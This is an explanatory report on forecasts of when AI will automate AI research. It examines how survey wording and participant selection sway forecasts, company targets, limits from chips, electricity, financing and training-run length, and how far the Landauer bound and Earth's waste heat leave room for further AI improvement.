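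Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* avoids this problem by having three judges review the top 20 AI papers of December 2026 and decide whether researchers produced them mainly "by giving an AI agent a single high-level research goal". The market stood at 11% in March 2026. It was very small, and its creator had a $1,000 side bet on "no". The judges could also miss the milestone entirely if companies keep their best research systems and those systems' discoveries secret.

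### What a change of wording does

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers provides the clearest measurement of how much a question's wording affects forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They gave all participants this definition but randomly split them into two groups. One group estimated the chance of this happening within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other estimated the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

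The 50% date was 34 years away based on the first group's answers and 17 years away based on the second group's. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and their headline date of 2047 depends on their choice to weight the two equally.

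The gap of almost seventy years that the AI Futures Project cites also comes from this survey, in which the forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. Participants who answered the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about what would be feasible. Forecasts of automated AI research can go wrong in the same way if one person imagines the laboratory's experiments and another imagines its managers handing over control.

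### Who answers, and what they can see

People with strong views about AI are more likely to take part in studies about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. In the interview study, ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. Participants said that company staff are also self-selected, because academics who believe strongly in fast progress often leave to join AI companies.

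Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. Volunteers who took a survey for 2025 gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who worry about the consequences. The survey's definition leaves out physical work, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference from 2047 or 2050.

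The volunteers are a biased sample, but their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI R&D were mostly right. The expert panel has repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though on a small set of problems. The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. These track records are a good reason to expect milestones earlier than the panel's medians, but the volunteers' accuracy about the next year's benchmarks does not show that they are right about 2030.

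Company researchers have seen more of the relevant evidence than outsiders. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding. Outsiders learn about this mostly from the companies. But this access does not make company researchers' forecasts reliable. One told Field and colleagues that a 40-hour time horizon was perhaps five doublings away, at four months each. That implied a date in spring 2027, but models reached about 40 hours by November 2026.

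People on both sides have interests that may affect what they say. Sceptical participants in the interviews said that companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics have reasons to be cautious, since reviewers reward criticism, and one said that people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Clark helped found Anthropic, which was claiming "early signs" of AI building AI when he made his forecast, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A forecast like his could attract investors, but it could also encourage governments to regulate his company. He relied mainly on public evidence, so readers can judge most of his argument without trusting him.

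### Company targets

OpenAI has set target dates without giving probabilities. It aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reports that the company said on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the first goal, though FutureSearch questioned whether the system was autonomous enough to count.

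A target is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't tell from the date alone how likely the company is to meet it. A company might choose a date it has an 80% chance of meeting, so that it can keep its promise, or one with a 20% chance, to make its staff work faster. The target does suggest that managers consider the goal possible, and it indicates where they will put money and chips. That investment makes success somewhat more likely. Clark uses targets as evidence of how much effort is going into automating AI research.

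What companies mean by their targets also changes. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. In the plan, OpenAI says that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a substantial part of its research together with its own researchers. This is a much weaker milestone than a superhuman AI researcher, because OpenAI could reach it while its human researchers remained essential. OpenAI published the plan on the day it confidentially filed for a stock market listing, when it had a strong reason to sound ambitious.

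A company could also miss a target it was technically able to meet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-signed the June plan. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September Pachocki was warning about the risks of recursive self-improvement and hoping for a slowdown. If OpenAI slowed down for that reason, missing its March 2028 target would be weak evidence of what its AI could have done by then.

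## Limits from chips, electricity and training time

To meet any date it sets for automating its research, OpenAI will need more chips each year, power to run them and money for both. Most forecasting models combine these needs into one input, the growth of computing power, which they project from past growth. If that growth slows before AI can do the research, AI could reach the milestone around the middle of the century instead of this decade. Forecasts treat training time separately, as a minimum delay between one generation of AI and the next.

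### The supply of chips

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Part of that growth came from a surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to match. Sales growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the change is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips.

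The leading AI companies have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

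Chip production has its own bottlenecks. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor closely together. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory and packaging among the bottlenecks that delay new data centres.

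Better chips have also increased the computing power each dollar buys, by about 49% a year since 2023. Much of the past improvement came from shrinking transistors, the switches that chips are made of. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when this will stop, using data on 1,948 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. The size of the transistors and the number of cores, the units that calculate in parallel, explain almost all the progress in that period. Its model assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom. Designers could then still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, until that reached a limit too.

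The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Under this projection, chip performance would level off at between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second, sometime between 2027 and 2035. The projection leaves out both chips with stacked layers of transistors and tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, so AI chips could keep improving after those dates. If they stopped improving, companies could add computing power only by buying more chips.

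### Electricity and grid connections

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Earlier in 2026 the IEA had projected a similar total of 950 terawatt-hours and expected electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year.

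Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more with each unit of power. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in each of 2024 and 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so its computing per unit of power rose by about a third each year. If all AI data centres improved at that rate, the IEA's projection would allow computing power to grow about 1.7-fold a year. In 2025, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity while the computing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled, which suggests that computing per unit of electricity roughly doubled. Repeating that gain every year would allow 2.5-fold annual growth under the same projection, though the gain may be overstated because some of the chips counted were probably not yet running. Both rates are well below the 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022.

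Much of the delay is in connecting data centres to the grid. A company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but waiting for new power lines and transformers can delay it. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. These include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The IEA thinks better equipment and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

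*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. That is about as much as Britain's peak demand, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese report on the same IEA outlook. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the entire market's current peak demand if companies built them all.

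Some developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power from gas. To supply a data centre reliably, they must install 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs, and gas turbines are scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025. The IEA estimates that such plants could supply 15–27 gigawatts by 2030, which would help the largest AI companies considerably but would not remove the need for the grid.

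### Why spending cannot keep multiplying

Companies' yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, quadrupling computing power every year requires multiplying spending by about 2.7 (4/1.49) annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030 and $139 trillion in 2032, more than the world's current yearly output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

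Financing could become a constraint much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they need savings or outside money, so growth in spending depends on whether investors expect AI to pay off. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that data centre spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, or about 45% a year. If chips keep improving at their present rate, companies could then buy about 2.2 times as much new computing power each year as the year before.

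A single company can grow faster than this for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, still a small part of the total, so it has room to continue for a few years.

### How slower growth produces late dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how a slowdown in computing power could affect the length of tasks AI can finish. They assume that software progress depends on experiment compute and not on labour. Once growth is steady, software efficiency then grows in proportion to experiment compute. Time horizons depend on training compute and software efficiency together, so

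growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If computing power starts taking twice as long to double, so do time horizons. Adding human researchers to the model changes this only slightly, because halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts to project that the company's compute growth would slow from about 2028. The 50% time horizon would then reach one month in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend had continued. The 80% horizon would reach one month seven years later than on the trend. Its delay is longer because it is further from one month when the slowdown begins, so more of its growth happens at the slower rate.

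Time horizons have grown much faster since then. At their recent pace, the 50% horizon would reach a working month around mid-2027, before a slowdown in 2028 could affect it.

The same thing happens with effective compute. Suppose that a milestone needs three more orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase, from the end of 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, cite estimates that software efficiency improves threefold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the milestone arrives in two years, at the end of 2028. (Their own conservative estimate of tenfold growth gives three years.)

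If the milestone needs nine orders of magnitude, four years at the present pace would supply almost six, leaving about three at the end of 2030. The table shows how many more years those three would take if training compute then grew more slowly.

| Yearly growth in training compute after 2030 | Years if software still improves sixfold a year | Years if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
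| 5-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2-fold | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 1.2-fold | 3.5 | 18 |
| 1.1-fold | 3.7 | 34 |

If computing power grows by only 10% a year and software slows with it, the milestone arrives in 2065. If a forecaster gave an 80% chance that three orders of magnitude are enough and a 20% chance that it takes nine, the median would be the end of 2028 whatever happened to chips later. The 90th percentile, however, could be anywhere from 2033 to 2065, depending on chip progress. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues have a similar shape, with Lifland's 90th percentile for an automated coder about four decades after his median.

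### The wait for each training run

A company could have any number of AI researchers and still have to wait for its next model to train before most improvements help with further research. If research for each generation takes R months and the training run takes T months, then

generations per year = 12 / (R + T)

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months and that the gap between major models is one to two years. AI labour could shrink the time between training runs (R) almost to zero, partly because the old model can keep doing research while the new one trains. The training time (T) would remain, so a company with three-month runs could complete at most four generations a year. The last column of the table shows how much each generation would have to improve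 software efficiency for a thousandfold gain in a year.

| Length of training run | Most generations in a year | Gain needed per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 5.6-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 1.3-fold |

Companies can shorten training runs by giving up some capability. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. In Forethought's central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. A sixth doubling would then halve the training time, so retraining makes acceleration take about 20% longer. Training time slows the fastest scenarios most. In an extreme case where a single doubling is enough to double the pace of research, retraining raises the requirement to two.

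The delay is longer if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought also modelled a loop that starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Under one set of assumptions, software efficiency became infinite after 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and 16 months if it took 100 days. The infinity is an artefact of the equation, but in this comparison, long runs tripled the length of the process. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

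Companies can also improve a model through further training, better tools and more efficient ways of running it, which can take effect sooner than a complete retraining. Forethought left these improvements out of its calculations and thinks they could allow very fast progress. But Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to use as much compute as the initial stage, or more. As companies get more of their progress from these later stages, the updates may become long training runs.

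### Whether better software gets around the limits

Genewein and colleagues calculate what would happen if spending on computing stopped growing. Hardware would still improve about 1.5-fold a year and software about threefold, so the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI research workforce that was too expensive for any company in 2030 could be affordable a few years later.

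Companies are getting more from their chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Past warnings about hardware have also been too pessimistic. In *The Transistor Cliff*, written soon after GPT-4 came out, Constantin noted that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. She calculated that if memory were the limiting factor, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030. It has instead grown more than threefold every year. Her calculation assumed that memory would keep improving at its old rate, though she mentioned ways around the problem, such as stacking memory in layers and rewriting algorithms to use it less.

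Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI may need far more compute, which would use up the savings from efficiency gains. The IEA's figures show this happening with electricity. The energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents and reasoning models can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation. Genewein and colleagues add that AI systems doing research at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

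The fourfold yearly saving also depends on software continuing to improve threefold a year when companies are no longer adding chips as quickly. Past data cannot show whether it would, because computing power grew throughout the period when researchers measured software progress. That depends largely on whether AI labour can replace the computing power used for experiments. If AI takes over the research before computing growth slows, its labour might keep software improving. If the slowdown comes first, human researchers will have fewer new chips and only partial help from AI, and software progress could slow too.

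The supply of chips, power and money matters little to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028, because data centres take about two years to build and companies have already started or planned most of those they will use by then. If the milestone is still several orders of magnitude away in 2030, supply could determine whether reaching it takes a few more years or several decades.

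## The Landauer bound and how much room physics leaves

Money can eventually relieve a shortage of chips or power, but not a physical limit. The Landauer bound, the least energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit, is the physical limit that comes up most often in debates about self-improving AI. Today's chips are so far above this minimum that it matters much more for how far AI could improve than for when AI could take over its own research.

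### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

A system's entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states it could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. A bit of memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero.

By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Heat Q raises the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by Q/T. Therefore

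Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the Landauer bound is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the principle in 1961. It covers every operation whose input cannot be worked out from its output, as Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) explain in *Information and thermodynamics*. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate loses no information, because its input is always the opposite of its output.

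Nobody tested the principle for about fifty years, partly because the heat is so small. Bérut and colleagues built a one-bit memory from a silica bead two micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser switched between two spots 10,000 times a second, and the bead could rest at either one, representing 0 or 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the energy barrier between the spots, moved the water to drag the bead towards the 0 spot, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded movements over a few hundred repetitions. The average fell to the Landauer bound when they erased slowly and was higher when they erased quickly. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the bound with a different kind of trap.

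### Why chips use far more than the minimum

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy use of CMOS chips, the kind in nearly all computers.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
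| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

An arithmetic operation erases many bits, so part of its cost is unavoidable. Most of the rest has three causes.

Reliability raises the energy a chip needs above the Landauer bound. A memory holds its value only if the barrier between its states is much higher than the energy of thermal motion, which is about kT. In the bead experiment, a barrier of 8 kT kept the bead in place for about 50 minutes on average, and a barrier of 2.2 kT for about ten seconds. A chip has billions of transistors that must almost never flip by accident, and Ho and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 to 100 times the energy of the bound.

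Erasing a bit faster takes more energy. The bead took seconds to erase one bit, while a transistor switches in about a ten-billionth of a second. To work that fast, chips discharge their transistors abruptly, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat.

Wires now probably use more energy than transistors. A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and the energy to charge each millimetre hardly falls when engineers make the chip's parts smaller. That energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would save three quarters of it. But at very low voltages a transistor passes almost as much current when it is off as when it is on, which wastes energy and makes errors more likely. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues doubt that practical ones could run below 0.1 volts.

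Cooling the chip would lower the bound, which is proportional to temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out to room-temperature surroundings.

Reversible computing could in principle avoid the bound, which applies only when information is lost. A reversible computer keeps enough of its inputs and intermediate results to reconstruct every step. After copying out the answer, it runs the calculation backwards, which clears its memory without erasing information. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which electric charge crossed a resistor without losing information and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2.

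Building a whole processor this way is much harder. Joseph Carlsmith found in his Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that the extra steps and memory would be manageable. The obstacle is the hardware, which would have to work extremely precisely and lose almost no energy while still running fast. Michael Frank, who researches such machines, told him that this would take engineering far more advanced than that of today's best devices.

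### The limit on a 20-watt brain

Carlsmith was trying to find out how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does. One of his methods starts from the brain's energy supply. The brain uses about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes at least 2.97 × 10^−21 joules. It can therefore erase at most

20 / (2.97 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An 8-bit arithmetic operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A computer using as much power as the brain could do at most just under 10^21 such operations per second. With present circuit designs, which erase about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, the limit is about 10^19.

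The Landauer bound restricts how many bits the brain erases, and a brain that used reversible processes might compute a great deal while erasing few. The bound therefore doesn't set a strict upper limit on the computing power needed to match a brain. Carlsmith nevertheless thought it very unlikely that matching the brain would take more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second, mainly because the brain's known mechanisms waste so much energy. A typical signal from a nerve cell in the cortex gives off at least 10^10 kT of energy but carries roughly one bit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was confident that the brain would need at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do the equivalent of one arithmetic operation. That would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

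Carlsmith's other methods gave lower numbers. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 would be needed. The Landauer calculation therefore rules out only extreme answers, those above about a million times his central estimate.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of brain-like AI drew on this work. If the brain needed a million times more computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate, and this raised training requirements by the same factor, a forecast of this kind would move about four years later at today's 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute. The delay would be longer if growth in chips slowed first. Most forecasts current at the end of 2026 depend much less on comparisons with the brain.

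Some forum writers have argued that the brain is close to the thermodynamic limit, which would leave machines little room to beat its energy efficiency. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this, and Carlsmith's figures for nerve signals support the reply. At 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, the brain does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That is somewhat better than today's chips but nearly a million times below the maximum irreversible computing might allow.

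### How much better chips could get

To estimate how far ordinary chips could improve, Ho and colleagues added up the energy that transistors and wires would use in a 4-bit operation:

energy = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch, and N is the number of switches, which they assume equals the number of wires charged. C is the wires' capacitance per metre (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage. They gave each quantity a range and repeatedly drew values from those ranges. With every quantity in the middle of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules, so perfecting the transistors alone would save only half the energy.

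Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could reach about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, with a likely range of 50 to 1,000 times. They calculated that at 200 times the H100's efficiency, a year of the world's energy supply would be enough for a training run of about 10^35 operations, roughly ten billion times the size of GPT-4's. The energy limits of chips therefore allow training runs far larger than any that companies can plan for now.

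The limit could affect costs earlier. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, computing would get only about 11 times cheaper. Any further drop would require cheaper electricity or more energy-efficient chips.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines these limits with others, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

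| Source of improvement | Room in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Chips, with present technology | 2 |
| Chips, if technology approaches the Landauer bound | 6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching Earth | 5 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | 14 |
| Software | 12 |

Forethought reached its figure of 6 orders of magnitude by assuming about 10 bit erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's best chips manage about 10^13. The assumption is generous, since present multiplication circuits use 512 erasures. Using that number lowers the figure by 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the extra energy needed for reliability lowers it by another one or two. Irreversible chips could then improve by only three or four orders of magnitude unless engineers found circuits that erased fewer bits, though reversible chips could improve further.

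### Where the software figure comes from

Software, at an estimated 12 orders of magnitude, is the largest single contribution that doesn't require solar collectors in space, but this estimate has the weakest support. The Landauer bound has almost no bearing on it, because the bound limits the number of operations per joule, not how much a model can learn from each operation.

Forethought used the human brain as a reference point. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 in its first thirty years. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train and would get as much out of each operation as a brain does. GPT-6 would then need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so software would have room to improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

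Both numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible for the brain, so the gap could be anywhere from three to seven orders of magnitude. The GPT-6 figure came from assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If training compute has instead grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, a model released in late 2026 would have used less than a tenth of 10^29 operations. The gap would then be under four orders of magnitude, assuming the model was as capable as a person.

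Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, for instance, and AI could learn from much better data. Evolution may also have missed better learning algorithms. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Tom Davidson, who made the estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude with Thomas Houlden, defended it in the forum thread *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. He had asked people with relevant expertise how large each kind of gain might be and had others review the answers. One critic asked why better data could improve learning "at least 3x and plausibly 300x" but not three million times. Davidson agreed that one component, a 3- to 30-fold allowance for fundamentally better algorithms, was "especially ungrounded".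 Another reader added up the upper ends of all the components and got 14, whereas Davidson had calculated 12 and rounded down to 10. With 14 as the upper end, Forethought's range would be 9 to 19.

Past gains are a poor guide here. Language models became 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of less than four orders of magnitude. Transistor costs fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, which shows that gains of that size are possible, but that hardware started far from its limits.

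Physics rules out finding better software by blind search. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) cites an estimate that the whole universe may have performed no more than 10^120 operations. Trying every possible 400-bit program would take more than that, so an AI that improves itself has to build on what it already knows, as human researchers do.

### From distance to time

Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to Ho and colleagues, and OpenAI's recent gains of a third per year imply a doubling time of 2.4 years. At 2.5 years per doubling, chips would take about 50 years to improve a millionfold. The table also shows how long each kind of improvement would last if AI made it ten times faster.

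| Improvement | Years at today's pace | Years at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2 orders of magnitude | 17 | 1.7 |
| Chips, 6 orders of magnitude | 50 | 5 |
| Software, 12 orders of magnitude | 15–25 | 1.5–2.5 |

The software row assumes that efficiency now improves threefold to sixfold a year. Progress would probably slow as it approached a limit, so the last few orders of magnitude would take longer than the table shows.

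These limits determine where improvement has to stop, but the date on which AI takes over its own research depends on when it matches a competent researcher, which requires much less improvement. Physical limits don't rule this out, because human brains already do the work on 20 watts each. The limits affect only the forecasts with the latest dates, because by the early 2040s present chip technology might have little efficiency left to gain, which would slow further progress.

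A ceiling also makes little difference to the timing of an explosion once one has begun. In the earlier example with returns to research of 1.3, the equation makes software efficiency infinite after about 81 months. A ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold gain, allows about 40 doublings, and the fortieth would finish only four days before that date. In practice, training runs take far too long for the equation to hold to the end.

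Davidson found something similar when he raised the upper end of his range from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year barely changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by roughly ten percentage points, from about 15%.

### Whether thermodynamics rules out a runaway

Jafari and colleagues use physical caps, including the energy needed to erase bits, to rule out infinite capability. The erasure cap is real but very high. A one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. At 10 erasures per operation, that allows 3.5 × 10^28 operations per second, about 3.5 million times what the same power supports today. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, and assuming equally good software, such a data centre could do the work of 10 million brains with today's chips and 35 trillion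 with chips at the limit.

Thermodynamics therefore rules out runaway improvement only if "runaway" means infinite growth. Most people who worry about it mean progress too fast for anyone to control, which would need only a tiny part of the room physics leaves. The argument also holds only if the power supply stays capped. If AI could pay for more data centres, its limit would rise with each one.

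*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies the same physics to learning. It proposes measuring how many bits of structure an AI system learns about its environment per joule and, separately, how much it can influence that environment per joule. A system with limited memory must eventually erase something old to learn something new, so the Landauer bound also limits how much it can learn per joule. At room temperature, the limit is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits (roughly 40 million terabytes) per joule.

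That limit holds only if we count everything the system uses. A system that received a steady supply of blank memory from outside could learn without erasing anything itself, because someone else had already used energy to blank it. Takahashi and Hayashi show that without a closed boundary, what a system learns need not be closely tied to the heat it gives off. They also caution that their measures depend on the chosen benchmark. The bound implies that energy efficiency cannot improve forever, but it doesn't measure how useful the bits are. A system could use as many bits to memorize noise as to learn how to design better chips.

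### Waste heat and the "Kelvin limit"

Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when this would make the planet too hot. They define the Kelvin limit as the point at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C. If energy use grows at a constant rate g, it arrives after

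t = 10/g years

The 10 is the natural logarithm of about 22,000, the factor by which energy use would have to grow to reach the limit. At 15% growth a year, energy use would reach the limit in 67 years.

The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C, so the real limit would come earlier than calculated. A larger problem makes the calculated limit too early. Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15% growth rate from the recent growth of data centres, which used less than 2 exajoules in 2025, but apply it to all the energy the world uses, 633 exajoules a year. The table shows the calculation from both starting points, and the time until waste heat alone would warm the planet by 3 °C.

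| What grows at 15% a year | Years to 3 °C of warming | Years to a 100 °C surface |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's energy use | 38 | 67 |
| Data centres only | 77 | 106 |

(The equation leaves out climate feedbacks, such as melting ice, which would bring the 3 °C dates forward.)

It is hard to imagine such growth lasting even 77 years, because data centres would then use about 290 times as much energy as the whole world does now. The IEA projects that their electricity use will grow by about 15% a year, but only to 2030. Earth-based solar power could not take the planet to the Kelvin limit, since it mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and all the sunlight reaching Earth carries less than half the energy required. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons why growth might slow first, including rising energy prices and better efficiency. They also note that companies are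 planning data centres in orbit, which would radiate their heat directly into space.

Heat is a more immediate problem inside chips. A reader's comment on *The Kelvin Limit* cites a 2003 calculation by Victor Zhirnov and colleagues that switches packed as densely as possible would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, even if each used only the minimum energy per bit. That is roughly a thousand times as much as the same area of the Sun's surface gives off. Chips near the Landauer bound would have to be less dense or run more slowly.

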